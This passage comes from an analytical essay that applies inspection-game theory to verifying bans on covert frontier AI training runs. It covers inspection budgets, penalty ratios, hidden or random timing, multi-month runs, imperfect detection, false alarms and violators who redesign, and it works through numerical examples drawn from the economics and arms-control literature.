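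Let rᵢ be the reward at site i and cᵢ the amount by which a certain inspection would reduce the violator's payoff there. The probability of an inspection is (rᵢ − δ)/cᵢ, where δ is the temptation that remains, which depends on the size of the budget. One example has seven sites worth between 7 and 30, sets every cᵢ to 1, and uses units of effort instead of probabilities. The first 5 units all go to the richest site, and the next 10 are split between the top two. The violator complies everywhere only once the inspector has 122 units.

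With a proportional penalty, an inspection turns a gain of rᵢ into a loss of b × rᵢ, so cᵢ = (1 + b) × rᵢ. Removing all temptation (δ = 0) then requires inspecting every site with probability 1/(1 + b). The schedule can again ignore what each site is worth, but only if the inspector has enough inspections to maintain that rate everywhere.

If a covert run would be worth 10, 5 and 1 at three data centres, and b = 4, full deterrence takes a 20% chance of inspection at each, or 0.6 inspections a month in total. If the inspector can carry out only half that many, the best probabilities are 16.7%, 13.3% and zero. A run at either of the first two sites then brings the developer 1.67 on average. The third site needs no inspections, because a run there would bring only 1 even without them. With a fixed penalty of 9 instead, full deterrence would take probabilities of 53%, 36% and 10%.

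Deutsch and colleagues also find that more resources can leave the inspector worse off. In the seven-site example, an inspector with 5 units of effort may lose by accepting up to 2.5 more, because the violator responds by spreading its violations over two sites. An inspector that could commit in advance would avoid this by leaving the extra effort unused.

Others have reached similar conclusions about where to inspect. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers an organisation, such as a hospital, that checks whether employees have viewed patients' records without good reason. The organisation sets one fine for all violations and chooses which record accesses to audit. Under the best policy, it either audits a target just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the employee's best alternative or doesn't audit it at all. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026),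 which covers many unequal agents at once, compares audit probabilities to road tolls, because both steer people away from one place and towards another.

To use these methods, the inspector has to estimate what each target is worth to the other side. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used software based on them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, concede that a defender generally doesn't know the attacker's payoffs exactly, and that the known algorithms that account for this uncertainty were practical only for small games. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, model a related uncertainty, in which an inspector searches several locations for hidden items that would do different amounts of damage, and assigns probabilities to what the adversary might have.

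An inspector can sometimes ignore the number of violations more easily than their value. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) has a result similar to von Stengel's. Its inspector places sensors around a network, and the best placement is the same for any number of attacks below a certain bound, so the inspector can plan as if there were only one. But this inspector counts undetected attacks and gives each the same weight.

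With several independent developers, the inspector also has to decide whether to divide its effort. According to Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, this depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If doubling the effort more than doubles the chance, the inspector should pick one developer at random and concentrate on it. If each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort across developers. Concentrating suits a site visit that is useless until the inspectors have matched the chips to their activity logs. Spreading is more likely to suit checks of random samples of stored records.

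None of these models combines sites of unequal value with a quota that an inspector can save for later. Deutsch and Golany's *Multiple agents finitely repeated inspection game with dismissals* follows several violators over many periods, but its inspector gets fresh resources each period and can't carry them over. Von Stengel lists several inspected parties with different targets as an extension of his game that remains to be studied. An inspector with, say, ten visits a year for five developers therefore has separate theories of when and where to go, but no proof that it can apply one after the other.

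### Which penalties grow with the stakes

Confiscating the model takes away something in proportion to its value, but that loss doesn't count toward b. The game already assumes that a developer who is caught doesn't get the reward, and b measures only what it loses beyond that. If confiscation is the only penalty, this further loss is the cost of the run. For a run that cost $500 million and would have brought a net gain of $10 billion, b is 0.05, and with three inspections in twelve months the developer can still expect to gain 74% of the run's value.

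Confiscation is still essential. A model is a file that the developer can copy, and if a copy survives, being caught may be profitable. In the one-month game, a developer that would keep half the reward after being caught has b = −0.5. The formula 1/(1 + b) then gives a required inspection probability of 2, so even certain inspection wouldn't deter it. Barring the developer from using the model has a similar weakness, because a regulator can stop a company from selling access to a model more easily than from using it in its own research.

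Inspectors who catch one run may also confiscate models from earlier runs. This makes the penalty heavier but no longer proportional. For example, two test runs worth 1 each might precede a main run worth 10. If being caught also means losing all earlier gains, the ratios for the three runs are b, b + 1 and b + 0.2. The inspector can still use the schedule for b, since every ratio is at least b, although this doesn't make the best use of the extra penalty.

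A suspension from training would be closer to proportional to the run's value, because a developer that gains a lot from one run would probably gain a lot from the next. This works only where some training remains legal, because under a general ban on frontier runs the developer would have no lawful ones to lose. A fine for each FLOP of prohibited training would be easier to calculate, but it would depend on the run's size, and an efficient developer may get far more value from the same computation.

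Between states, the main penalty may be the other side's response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused frontier development. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, the other resumes too, and the cheat ends up in a race instead of ahead. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a country that develops secretly gains 0.7 relative to cooperating if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival responds, so b is about 2.1. Doubling the value of strategic control raises both the gain and the loss to 2.1, so b falls to 1. In the example with twelve months and three inspections, the developer's expected gain would rise from 0.27 to 1.16.

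This penalty therefore grows with the stakes, but more slowly than the reward does. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, b would keep falling towards about 0.43 as strategic control became more valuable. But higher stakes also make the threat more believable, because the rival will resume only if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and danger of a race. When there is little to win, it may prefer to stay paused.

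Other penalties are fixed or capped. A fine with a legal maximum doesn't grow with the run's value once it reaches that maximum, and a fine based on turnover depends on the company's size. A court could in principle set a fine at several times what the run was worth, and the inspector wouldn't need to know that value in advance, because the developer knows what is at stake. But a court can't take more than the company owns, so if a run might bring the developer more than its entire present worth, even a nominally proportional fine becomes a fixed penalty.

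Scher and Thiergart expect the gains from breaking an AI agreement to look very large, and they allow for states spending billions of dollars to evade verification. They want verification and enforcement to make violations many times more costly, for example by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. A developer bears such costs whether or not an inspector catches it, so the costs both reduce its reward and add to its loss if caught. If the reward and the fixed penalty are both 9, concealment that costs the developer 6 leaves it with a net reward of 3 and a loss of 15 if caught. That raises b from 1 to 5 and cuts the expected gain from 4.97 to 0.51.

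## Theory: what changes when the developer cannot see or count inspections

In the game with a fixed budget, the developer saw every inspection, so it could wait until the inspector had none left. A developer that can't see inspections never knows when they have run out.

### Inspections that nobody sees

Take twelve months and three inspections again, but suppose the inspector picks three months at random and the developer notices nothing. Whichever month the developer chooses for its run, the chance of an inspection is 3/12, or 1/4. Waiting teaches it nothing, so December is no safer than January. On average the run brings

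(3/4) × r − (1/4) × b × r,

which is zero at b = 3 and negative for any heavier penalty. With m inspections in n months, the threshold is b = (n − m)/m. The inspector can't improve on the uniform draw, because its monthly chances have to add up to three and the developer would choose whichever month had the lowest.

The table compares this with the game in which the developer sees and counts inspections, using von Stengel's formula for the latter.

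| Penalty ratio b | Developer's expected gain, inspections seen | Developer's expected gain, inspections unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750r | 0.750r |
| 1 | 0.552r | 0.500r |
| 2 | 0.404r | 0.250r |
| 3 | 0.298r | 0 |
| 4 | 0.223r | 0 |
| 9 | 0.066r | 0 |

Hiding the inspections achieves little when the penalty is light, because the developer will risk a run anyway. It achieves the most at b = 3, where it removes a gain of almost 0.3r. More inspections lower the threshold. With a penalty equal to the reward, six hidden inspections a year deter the developer completely, while six that it can count leave it a gain of 0.184r.

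Hidden inspections also make the timetable simpler. With visible inspections, the inspector had to hold some back, and how many depended on b. The uniform draw doesn't depend on b at all. For a single run, then, the inspector can ignore the run's value when choosing dates even if the penalty is fixed, although the value still affects how many inspections it needs. With a fixed penalty of 9, three unseen inspections deter any run worth up to 3. A run worth 9 still brings the developer 4.5 on average, not much less than the 4.97 it could expect if it saw the inspections. (As before, this assumes that a run is worth the same in every month.)

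Planning several runs doesn't help the developer either. If it gets away with a run in January, it learns that nobody inspected that month. All three inspections must then fall in the other eleven months, so the chance of an inspection in February rises from 25% to 27%.

A drawback is that the developer can't tell whether the inspections are happening. If each one costs money, an inspector who expects compliance will be tempted to skip some, and the developer may guess this. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) discusses a model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman in which inspections are invisible and can detect only a violation in progress. Some violations have to occur in that model, because the inspector can show that it has been inspecting only by catching one. They become very rare if both sides care enough about the future. An inspector could again seal its schedule in advance,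 then open it at the end of the year along with its records of what it checked.

Inspection dates must stay secret until the inspection happens. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ran a twelve-round simulation of audits of online platforms that report on their own content moderation. They compared a single audit, four audits at regular intervals and four at random dates. When a company misreported all the time, detection took five rounds with the single audit, two with regular audits and an average of 1.3 with random ones. When a company knew the dates and adapted to them, the audits detected nothing under any of the three schedules.

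The random timetable failed because the company could see the draw in advance. Burnat and Davidson also describe a version in which the company knows only the odds. They didn't run it, but they expect that the company would no longer be guaranteed to escape detection. Four hidden audits in twelve rounds have a one-in-three chance of falling on any given round. By the calculation above, that would be enough to deter a single violation if the audits are reliable and b is at least 2.

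### What a developer can see

A developer will almost certainly notice a site visit, since someone has to let the inspectors in, but it may not know whether anyone has looked at a remote meter reading. The inspector could collect readings all year and decide privately which months to analyse, although a reading that often fails to reveal a run would deter less than a visit.

With stored records, the inspector can wait until a month is over before deciding whether to check it. Suppose both sides meet every January, draw three of the previous year's months at random and check the records for those. The developer sees the draw, but only after deciding whether to train in each month, when that month still had a 1/4 chance of being checked. Because the draw is open, the developer also has less reason to doubt that the inspections are real. But the records have to be complete and hard to alter,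 and the inspector may not find a run until up to a year after it happened. By then the developer may have used the model a lot, which lowers b.

A developer with several sites may find it easier to count inspections. If an agreement allows three visits a year to each developer, then after the first visit to one data centre, the developer knows that only two remain for all the others. It may also hear about visits elsewhere from the press, suppliers or other developers.

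An inspector can make counting harder by pooling its visits. If it has fifteen visits a year for five developers with one site each and promises each developer three, a developer knows after its third visit that no more will come that year. Instead, the inspector could draw fifteen of the sixty possible combinations of site and month at random. A developer visited in January, February and March then knows that twelve visits remain for 57 combinations. Its chance of a visit in April is 21%, which is enough to deter a run at b = 4, where the threshold is 20%. The chance drops below 20% only after an unusual number of visits, such as five by September, and even then the developer would expect to gain only about 2% of the run's value.

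Pooling requires no extra visits, but each developer would have to accept more than three visits in about a third of years. It also works only if the developers don't tell each other about their visits. A single company that owned all five sites could count its visits and work out how many of the fifteen remained.

### Making visible inspections harder to count

If inspections have to be visible, the inspector might keep its budget secret. At b = 4, a developer that has seen three visits will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a fourth in the coming month is at least 20%. If an inspector with visits left would have a 40% chance of coming that month, the developer will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that any visits are left.

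The inspector would find it hard to sustain that belief by bluffing. A developer that has never seen a fourth visit in ten years will conclude that there won't be one, so the inspector must sometimes have a larger budget and pay for it. Secrecy may also be politically awkward, because legislatures want to know what an agency spends and states usually want a limit on visits written into the treaty.

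Fixing the monthly chance of a visit instead of the total, as von Stengel suggests, would also make counting useless. At b = 4 the chance has to be just over 20%, which gives an average of 2.4 visits a year but more than three in about one year in five. If the inspector stops at three anyway, the developer can count again and is better off than before. The inspector then has a 38% chance of using up all three visits before December, compared with 22% under the schedule designed for a fixed budget, which holds more visits back.

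An inspector could handle years with many inspections by keeping some in reserve. If the agreement allows six visits a year, an inspector using the 20% rule has a 1.2% chance of using them all before December and still averages about 2.4 visits a year. The reserve therefore adds little to the cost of visits, but the inspector needs enough trained people on call for six. The developer also has to accept that all six visits might happen, which may be harder to negotiate.

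The parties could also leave the end of the period uncertain. Suppose the inspector has one inspection, b = 4, and after each month there is a one-in-twelve chance that the period ends and the developer's opportunity disappears. Let p be the monthly chance of an inspection and W the developer's expected gain, in units of r, while the inspector still has its inspection. A developer that complies has an 11/12 chance of reaching another month. By then the inspector has either used its inspection, so the developer can gain 1, or kept it, so the developer's prospects are still W. Complying and violating are equally good when

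W = (11/12) × [p + (1 − p) × W] = 1 − 5p.

The solution is p = 9.7% and W = 0.52. With a period of exactly twelve months, the developer's gain would be 0.69. An uncertain end helps because a developer that waits may lose its chance.

This advantage disappears if each period is followed by another with a new inspection. As with the yearly lottery, a patient developer will eventually find the inspector with no inspections left, so only a fall in the run's value would discourage waiting.

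### Random or predictable timing

Economists mostly study a different problem, in which the inspector can have as many inspections as it is willing to pay for. The developer then has no reason to count them, and the question is which timetable secures compliance most cheaply. Economists reach different answers, mainly because they assume different things about how long the effects of a breach last and whether the inspector can commit to a schedule.

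*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches between high and low from time to time. Effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. The inspector can commit to any timetable, and there are no fines.

Effort today helps the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates the firm less than a near one. With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection. The inspector has to keep the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. If inspections come at random with the same chance at every moment, the incentive can be just strong enough at all times.

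For example, suppose the incentive from a future inspection decays at a rate of 1 per year, and the firm needs at least half the incentive that an immediate inspection would give. Under the formulas of Varas and colleagues, fixed inspections must then come every 8.3 months, but random ones only every 12 months on average.

Random inspections are less useful than scheduled ones for gathering information, because some come soon after the last one, when little has changed. If the inspector mainly wants to know the firm's quality, fixed dates are best. If it cares about both information and deterrence, the best policy is to wait for a while after each inspection, then inspect with some probability on a set date, and after that inspect at random times. An inspector of AI developers might similarly count chips once a year to keep its inventory up to date, and use surprise visits to deter covert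 runs.

In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) reach the opposite conclusion about incentives. This is the published version of the paper by Wagner and Knoepfle (Peter Wagner now writes as Peter Achim). In their model, a firm must stay compliant over time, for example by maintaining a working system of risk controls, but compliance can lapse despite the firm's best efforts. The firm reports lapses and pays a fine for them, and the inspector occasionally checks a firm that reports compliance. The inspector cannot commit in advance to an inspection schedule.

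In the best arrangement for this inspector, the firm always tells the truth. An inspection therefore only confirms what the inspector already believes, and the inspector would rather save the money. It inspects anyway because a firm that notices a missed visit will conclude that nobody is checking and stop making an effort. The firm can easily notice a missed visit if both sides know the date, but random dates make this hard. Predictable inspections are therefore best here because they give the inspector a reason to carry them out, although they are less effective against the firm. Achim and Knoepfle show that if the inspector could commit to inspecting, it could secure the same compliance at a lower cost with random visits.

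They suggest two ways to get that commitment. The first is for one authority to choose the dates while another carries out the inspections. German banking supervision works roughly like this, with the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin scheduling audits that the Bundesbank carries out. The second is for an inspector responsible for many firms to inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results, so everyone can see it is doing its job even though no firm knows when its turn will come. The second method would be difficult for frontier AI because there are so few developers.

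The case for fixed inspection dates is stronger the longer a covert run's traces last. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the cost of predictable inspections grows without limit as compliance becomes less persistent, because the firm can let compliance lapse and restore it before the next inspection. If chips keep reliable logs for a year, an annual inspection on a known date could still find a run from the previous spring. If the traces disappear within weeks, the developer only has to avoid training in the weeks before the inspection.

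Even when inspectors can commit, random timing isn't always best. Achim and Knoepfle cite a result by Ball and Knoepfle that random inspections give better incentives when the inspected party must prevent a breakdown, and fixed dates do when it must achieve a breakthrough. In the breakdown case, neglect may end the project before the inspectors arrive. Suppose a neglected project has a 50% chance of surviving each month. An inspection after exactly two months has a 25% chance of finding it still running. If a coin toss decides between one month and three, the average wait is the same, but the chance rises to 31%. In the breakthrough case, someone who takes the funding without working prolongs the project, so a later inspection remains a threat.

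A covert run seems closer to the breakdown case. The developer may finish it, or a leak may expose it, before the inspectors come, so a distant inspection would deter the developer less. This favours random dates, provided the inspector can commit. But commitment may not be essential in every setting. Achim and Knoepfle (2025) model an inspector who repeatedly decides whether to approve resources for someone who must remain eligible, and find that inspections are random when trust is high.

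A past inspection can also strengthen later deterrence, whereas in the game with a fixed budget it helps the developer by leaving fewer inspections for later. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models a regulator that pays an extra cost whenever it starts inspecting after a break, for instance to hire specialists. The regulator is rewarded for convictions, and firms see only those. After a conviction, firms infer that the regulator is active and can keep inspecting without paying that cost again, so they offend less for a while. If no further conviction follows, they gradually become less cautious.

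As an invented example, suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the regulator, an inspection costs 1, and starting to inspect after being idle costs another 2. In a one-period version of the game, firms offend 30% of the time if they know the regulator has been idle and 10% if they know it has been inspecting, because at those rates the expected value of a conviction equals the cost of inspecting. Without the start-up cost, past convictions would make no difference.

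Something similar could happen with data centres, since a first inspection requires an inventory and people who understand the site, and a second costs less. But a strict quota would have the opposite effect. The role of convictions also fits poorly with a ban on frontier runs, where a single detected violation might end the agreement. Dilmé and Garrett find that if the regulator cares only about preventing offences, lasting deterrence is still possible, but so is an outcome in which the regulator never inspects and deters nobody.

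A few economic models do limit the inspector's resources. According to Varas and colleagues, Solan and Zhao (2019) study a regulator that can visit only so many firms in each period. It can't achieve full compliance, so it tries to maximize compliance over time. But the limit applies to each period separately, so a visit today doesn't reduce the number it can make next year.

Random inspections can also be concentrated in bursts. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that police may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance, and find support for this in Belgian traffic data. Suppose b = 4, so that deterrence takes a 20% chance of inspection, and the inspector can inspect only 10% of the time on average. Spreading inspections evenly deters nobody, but raising the chance to 20% in half the months, and announcing which months, deters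 people in those months. This works for speeding because drivers who slow down during a crackdown don't save the speeding up for later, whereas a developer planning a single run can move it to another month.

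## Theory: runs that last months, inspections that miss, and violators who carry on

In the games so far, a covert run fits into one month, an inspection in that month always finds it, and the game ends once it is found. Real runs can last longer, and the run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips takes a little over three months. An inspection can also miss a run, and a developer that has paid its fine may try again.

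### Runs that last for months

Take three inspections a year again, in months that the inspector picks at random and the developer can't see. A run of D months escapes if all m inspections fall in the other n − D months. Of the C(n, m) equally likely draws, C(n − D, m) have this property, so the run escapes with probability

C(n − D, m)/C(n, m).

For a three-month run, the chance of escape is C(9, 3)/C(12, 3) = 84/220, or 0.382. If e is the chance of escape, the developer's average gain from the run is e × r − (1 − e) × b × r, so deterrence requires a penalty ratio b above e/(1 − e).

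| Length of the run | Chance of escape | Penalty ratio needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.750 | 3.00 |
| 2 months | 0.545 | 1.20 |
| 3 months | 0.382 | 0.62 |
| 4 months | 0.255 | 0.34 |
| 6 months | 0.091 | 0.10 |

A small budget is therefore much more effective against longer runs. The extra length also offsets some of the weakness of fixed penalties. With a fixed penalty of 9, a developer gains 4.5 on average from a run worth 9 that takes one month, but loses 2.1 on average if the same run takes three months.

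The developer can shorten the run by using more chips. To finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, it would need about 96,000 chips instead of 30,000. That would raise the chance of escape from 0.38 to roughly 0.75, but the extra chips would cost over $2 billion at the H100's release price, and the developer would have to hide them too.

Against a run that can't be interrupted, the inspector can do better than a purely random draw. Visits in April, August and December catch every run of four months or more, even if the developer knows the dates. For a three-month run, the inspector could choose with equal probability among four timetables:

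- March, June and September
- April, July and October
- March, July and October
- March, June and October

Each timetable leaves exactly one quarter of the year without a visit and catches a run at any other time. The chance of escape falls from 0.382 to 0.25, and the penalty ratio needed to deter falls from 0.62 to 0.33. No schedule can do better, because three visits always leave at least one of the four quarters without a visit.

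Spacing helps even more when the developer can see the visits. The year then works like von Stengel's game with four stages and three inspections, and the developer's expected gain is r/(b³ + 4b² + 6b + 4). If the penalty equals the reward, the gain is 0.067r, compared with 0.552r for a one-month run.

But training software routinely saves its progress, so a developer can pause a run and resume it later. None of the four timetables includes January, February, May, August, November or December. A developer that trained only in those months could complete a run of up to six months without an inspection. The random draw doesn't have this weakness, because its formula applies to any D months, whether or not they are consecutive. It is the best schedule against a developer that can pause freely and can't see the inspections. Spaced visits are better only if pausing leaves traces that the next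 visit would find.

As with one-month runs, the inspector can choose the dates without knowing what a single run is worth, unless the visits are visible and the penalty is fixed. But spacing the visits requires knowing how short a run could be.

### Findings that come too late

Traces that outlast a run have the same effect as a longer run. If a one-month run leaves readable logs for another two months, an inspection in any of the three months exposes it, and its chance of escape falls from 0.75 to 0.382. A December run has a slightly better chance, 0.75 × 0.545, or 0.41, because its traces last into the next year, whose inspections are drawn separately. If the agreement expired on 31 December, the chance of escape would be 0.75, since there would be no later inspections to find the logs.

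This assumes that a late finding hurts the developer as much as an early one. By the time inspectors read the logs, the developer may have finished the model and hidden a copy. If it then incurs the penalty but keeps the whole reward, deterring the one-month run requires a penalty ratio of 1.21, about twice the 0.62 that would be enough if the inspector could still take the model away. If a late finding has no consequences, the traces add no deterrence and the required ratio goes back to 3.

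Slow analysis causes a similar loss. If inspectors need a month to interpret what they collect, a visit in the last month of a three-month run produces a finding after the run is complete. Only visits in the first two months can produce a finding in time, so the required ratio rises from 0.62 to 1.2. With a two-month delay, the ratio is 3, the same as for a one-month run with no delay.

Nuclear inspectors call this kind of deadline a conversion time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it for each nuclear material as the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Avenhaus and Krieger list conversion times from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. In their "critical time" games, the inspector succeeds only by finding the violation before such a deadline. For a covert run, the deadline might be the end of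 training, or earlier if other states need time to respond.

In other games, each extra day before detection helps the violator and hurts the inspector. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies one in which the violator sees each visit and can then decide whether to start a violation.

Suppose the inspector has k visits during the year, a final check always happens at the end, and each inspection finds any violation already under way. If the inspector spaces the visits evenly, no violation can go undetected for longer than 1/(k + 1) of the year. The violator can get that much on average by choosing at random between starting in January and starting just after one of the visits. With three visits, the expected delay before detection is three months. The best dates don't depend on the penalty or the value of the violation, because in this game the violator always violates. The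 inspector would still need those payoffs to work out whether a three-month delay deters anyone.

With one visit, the expected delay is six months if the violator can see the visit. If the violator can't, the inspector can reduce the delay to 4.4 months by choosing the date at random from a suitable distribution. This second game is from a 1982 paper by Diamond on quality control, where the "violator" is a machine that might break down at the worst moment. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends the game to an inspection that may miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

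When inspections can miss violations, the best inspection dates change and the expected delay before detection grows. If the single visible visit has only a 50% chance of finding a violation and the final check always works, the inspector should come a third of the way through the year instead of halfway, and the expected delay rises from six months to eight. A violation missed at an early visit can still run for a long time, but a later visit would make starting in January too attractive.

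Games about delay fit the case of a developer secretly using a prohibited model, since the benefits may grow month by month. Games with a deadline are a better fit for a training run, because a half-trained model may be worth little.

### Inspections that miss a run

If an inspection finds a run with probability g, a developer that violates during an inspection loses b × r with probability g and gains r otherwise. Its average loss is

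g × b × r − (1 − g) × r.

Dividing by r gives an effective penalty ratio of g × b − (1 − g). With g = 1/2 and b = 9, the effective ratio is 4.

Rinderle, in a German book of 1996, studied Dresher's game with both missed violations and false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the version with only missed violations for any number of months and inspections. As long as the effective ratio is positive, the inspector can use the ordinary schedule with the effective ratio in place of b. For twelve months, three visible inspections and a run of one month, this gives:

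| Penalty ratio b | Developer's expected gain, every inspection works | Developer's expected gain, half of them work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552r | 0.750r |
| 3 | 0.298r | 0.552r |
| 9 | 0.066r | 0.223r |

Deterrence weakens most when penalties are heavy. At b = 9 the developer's gain more than triples, because the inspector was relying on a small chance of imposing a large loss.

The effective ratio turns negative when g is below 1/(1 + b). The developer then expects to profit from a violation even if it knows that an inspector is coming. Avenhaus and Krieger show that it violates with certainty, and that the inspector can do no better than choose its months at random. They think such a schedule will appeal to practitioners because it depends on neither the payoffs nor the detection probability, but it does not deter the developer. Deterrence in the one-month game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues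 requires the same minimum detection probability. Above it, the required chance of an inspection is 1/(g × (1 + b)), so an inspector who detects violations half the time has to come twice as often as one who always detects them.

A long run gives the inspector more than one chance. When three unseen inspections fall at random in a year, the number that fall within a three-month run is 0, 1, 2 or 3 in 84, 108, 27 and 1 of the 220 possible draws. If each of them misses with probability 1/2, the chance of escape is

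(84 + 108/2 + 27/4 + 1/8)/220 = 0.659.

Deterrence then takes a penalty ratio of about 1.93, three times the 0.62 needed when inspections always work. For a one-month run the ratio rises from 3 to 7, and for a six-month run from 0.10 to 0.69. (The 50% is only an example. What inspections can really detect is a matter for measurement.)

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a disguise that works at one visit will probably work at the next. Suppose half of all runs are invisible to every inspection and the other half are visible to all of them. A six-month run then escapes with probability 0.545 instead of 0.409. Extra visits can't reduce this probability below one half, so no number of them will deter a developer whose penalty is smaller than its reward. An inspector would then do better to look for a different kind of evidence than to repeat the same visit.

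For a single run, the schedule can still ignore the reward, because both parts of the average loss are proportional to r. With several runs this stops being true. Take two months, one visible inspection, b = 3 and g = 1/2. If the developer plans one run worth 1, the inspector should come in month 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that it plans two runs, each worth 1. A first run that survives an inspection in month 1 is now more valuable, because it leaves month 2 free for the second. Setting complying equal to violating gives

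p = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2),

so p = 2/5. If the second run were worth 2, the inspector would need p = 1/2. This breaks the independence that von Stengel proved for perfect inspections, even though the penalties are still proportional. Von Stengel names inspection errors as a possible extension of his model but doesn't work it out.

### False alarms

An inspector can usually miss fewer runs by treating more things as suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms. False alarms take up the inspector's time and lead to an investigation, a delay or a damaged reputation for an innocent developer. A developer faces this risk even if it follows the rule, which makes complying less attractive.

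Suppose a false alarm costs the developer an average of h per inspection, after allowing for how rarely one happens. With two months and one visible inspection that always detects a run, Avenhaus and Krieger have a solution that amounts to

p = (1 + h/r)/(2 + b).

Without false alarms, this equals 1/(2 + b), as in the original game. If b is 9 and one innocent inspection in ten leads to a false alarm that lowers the developer's payoff by 5, then h = 0.5. For a run worth 1, the inspector should then inspect in month 1 with probability 13.6%, up from 9.1% without false alarms. The developer's expected gain, compared with complying throughout, rises by the same amount. For a run worth 10, the probability is only 9.5%.

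The inspector therefore needs to know the reward again. It could ignore the reward only if false alarms did more harm when the run at stake was worth more, which seems unlikely when the harm is a wasted week of investigation.

Frequent false alarms can make even monthly inspections fail to deter. If an innocent developer loses an average of 0.6 per inspection, it loses 7.2 over twelve inspections in a year. With b = 4, a developer that commits a violation worth 1 and is caught in January loses only 4, so it would rather violate right away. This extreme result depends on the model's assumption that false alarms stop once a violation has taken place. A real violator would probably face more investigations afterwards.

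General solutions are hard to find here. Even with three months and two inspections, Avenhaus and Krieger have to separate three cases, some with subcases, and they consider a formula for larger numbers infeasible.

### Violators who carry on

In a 1963 report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Harold Kuhn analysed inspections that continue after the inspector catches a violation. Minoru Sakaguchi later solved games of this kind, using smugglers and customs patrols as the players. In his 1994 version, a smuggler can make up to a given number of trips. The smuggler gains 1 from each successful trip, loses 1 if the patrol catches them, and can go out again either way.

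Sakaguchi's patrol uses the same odds as von Stengel's inspector with b = 1, and the smuggler's expected gain from two trips is exactly twice that from one. When detection doesn't end the game and the trips don't interfere with each other, each trip is a separate gamble against the same schedule. The schedule that is best against one trip is therefore best against all of them, and the gains add up. This holds even if the trips differ in value, as long as the penalty ratio is the same for each.

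With two runs of equal value, twelve months, three visible inspections and b = 1, a developer's expected gain is 1.10r if play continues after detection and 0.95r if detection ends it. The limited budget is less effective when play continues because a developer that is caught can still attempt the second run.

However, Sakaguchi's formula counts all the remaining trips as successful once the patrols have run out, even if fewer nights than trips remain. If the developer is limited to one violation per month, it may not have time for all its runs. For three months, one inspection and two equal runs, this limit reduces the developer's gain from r to 0.94r and raises the chance of an inspection in month 1 from 1/4 to 5/17. So the schedule can ignore the number and value of the runs if the developer can carry out several at once, for example in different data centres, but not if it has to do them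 one after another.

Requiring the smuggler to make all its trips, as Sakaguchi's earlier version from 1977 does, is another small change but has a larger effect. The patrol should then go out with probability m/n, whatever the number of trips, and the smuggler gains 1 − 2m/n from each one. With three patrols in twelve nights, the gain is 0.5, compared with 0.552 for a smuggler that can stay at home when the patrol is sure to be out.

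In Ferguson and Melolidakis's model, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe it, the smuggler loses 1 if captured but can avoid capture by paying a smaller amount. A company that can settle a case and keep operating is in much the same position. If the full penalty equals the reward but the company can settle for half the penalty, the inspection probability needed to deter it in the one-month game rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

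Von Stengel points out that all these games also assume that the inspector learns of every violation. This assumption is more plausible for customs officers, who may see smuggled goods reach the market, than for an inspector looking for a covert training run.

### Violators who redesign

A company may also change its conduct after being caught, so that the inspector has to learn to recognise the violation again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can pay for a redesign after each sanction. Because sanctions have an upper limit, the game has three possible equilibria:

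- **Full compliance:** the firm never starts the harmful conduct.
- **Harm until recognition:** the firm starts, but stops for good once the regulator has caught it.
- **Persistent redesign:** the firm alters the violation each time and carries on.

Better monitoring can move the firm from "persistent redesign" to "harm until recognition", but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that amount, it catches more violations without reducing the total harm.

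Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a firm earns 1 for each month it violates, and p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation in a given month. Detection brings a fine of 4, after which the firm can stop or spend 2 on a redesign. A violation lasts 1/p months on average, so a new one is worth 1/p − 4 before the redesign cost. The firm keeps redesigning if p is below 1/6, stops after the first detection if p is between 1/6 and 1/4, and never starts if p is above 1/4.

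Raising p from 5% to 10% doubles the number of cases from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, but the firm still violates every month. Raising it to just over 1/6 ends the violation after about six months. If a regulator can't afford to reach that threshold, spending more would therefore add to its work without reducing violations.

Jin and colleagues find that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from 2 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 17% to 22%. The threshold also rises with the value of the violation. If the firm earned 2 a month, with the original fine and redesign cost, the regulator would need a monthly detection chance of 33%. So a regulator with capped fines has to know roughly what the violation is worth to the firm before it can tell whether its monitoring will achieve anything.

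The model fits a company facing capped fines better than a state that has broken a treaty, since the state may not get a second chance. But a developer could also redesign a covert run, for instance by spreading it over smaller clusters or changing the training method so that its power use looks different.

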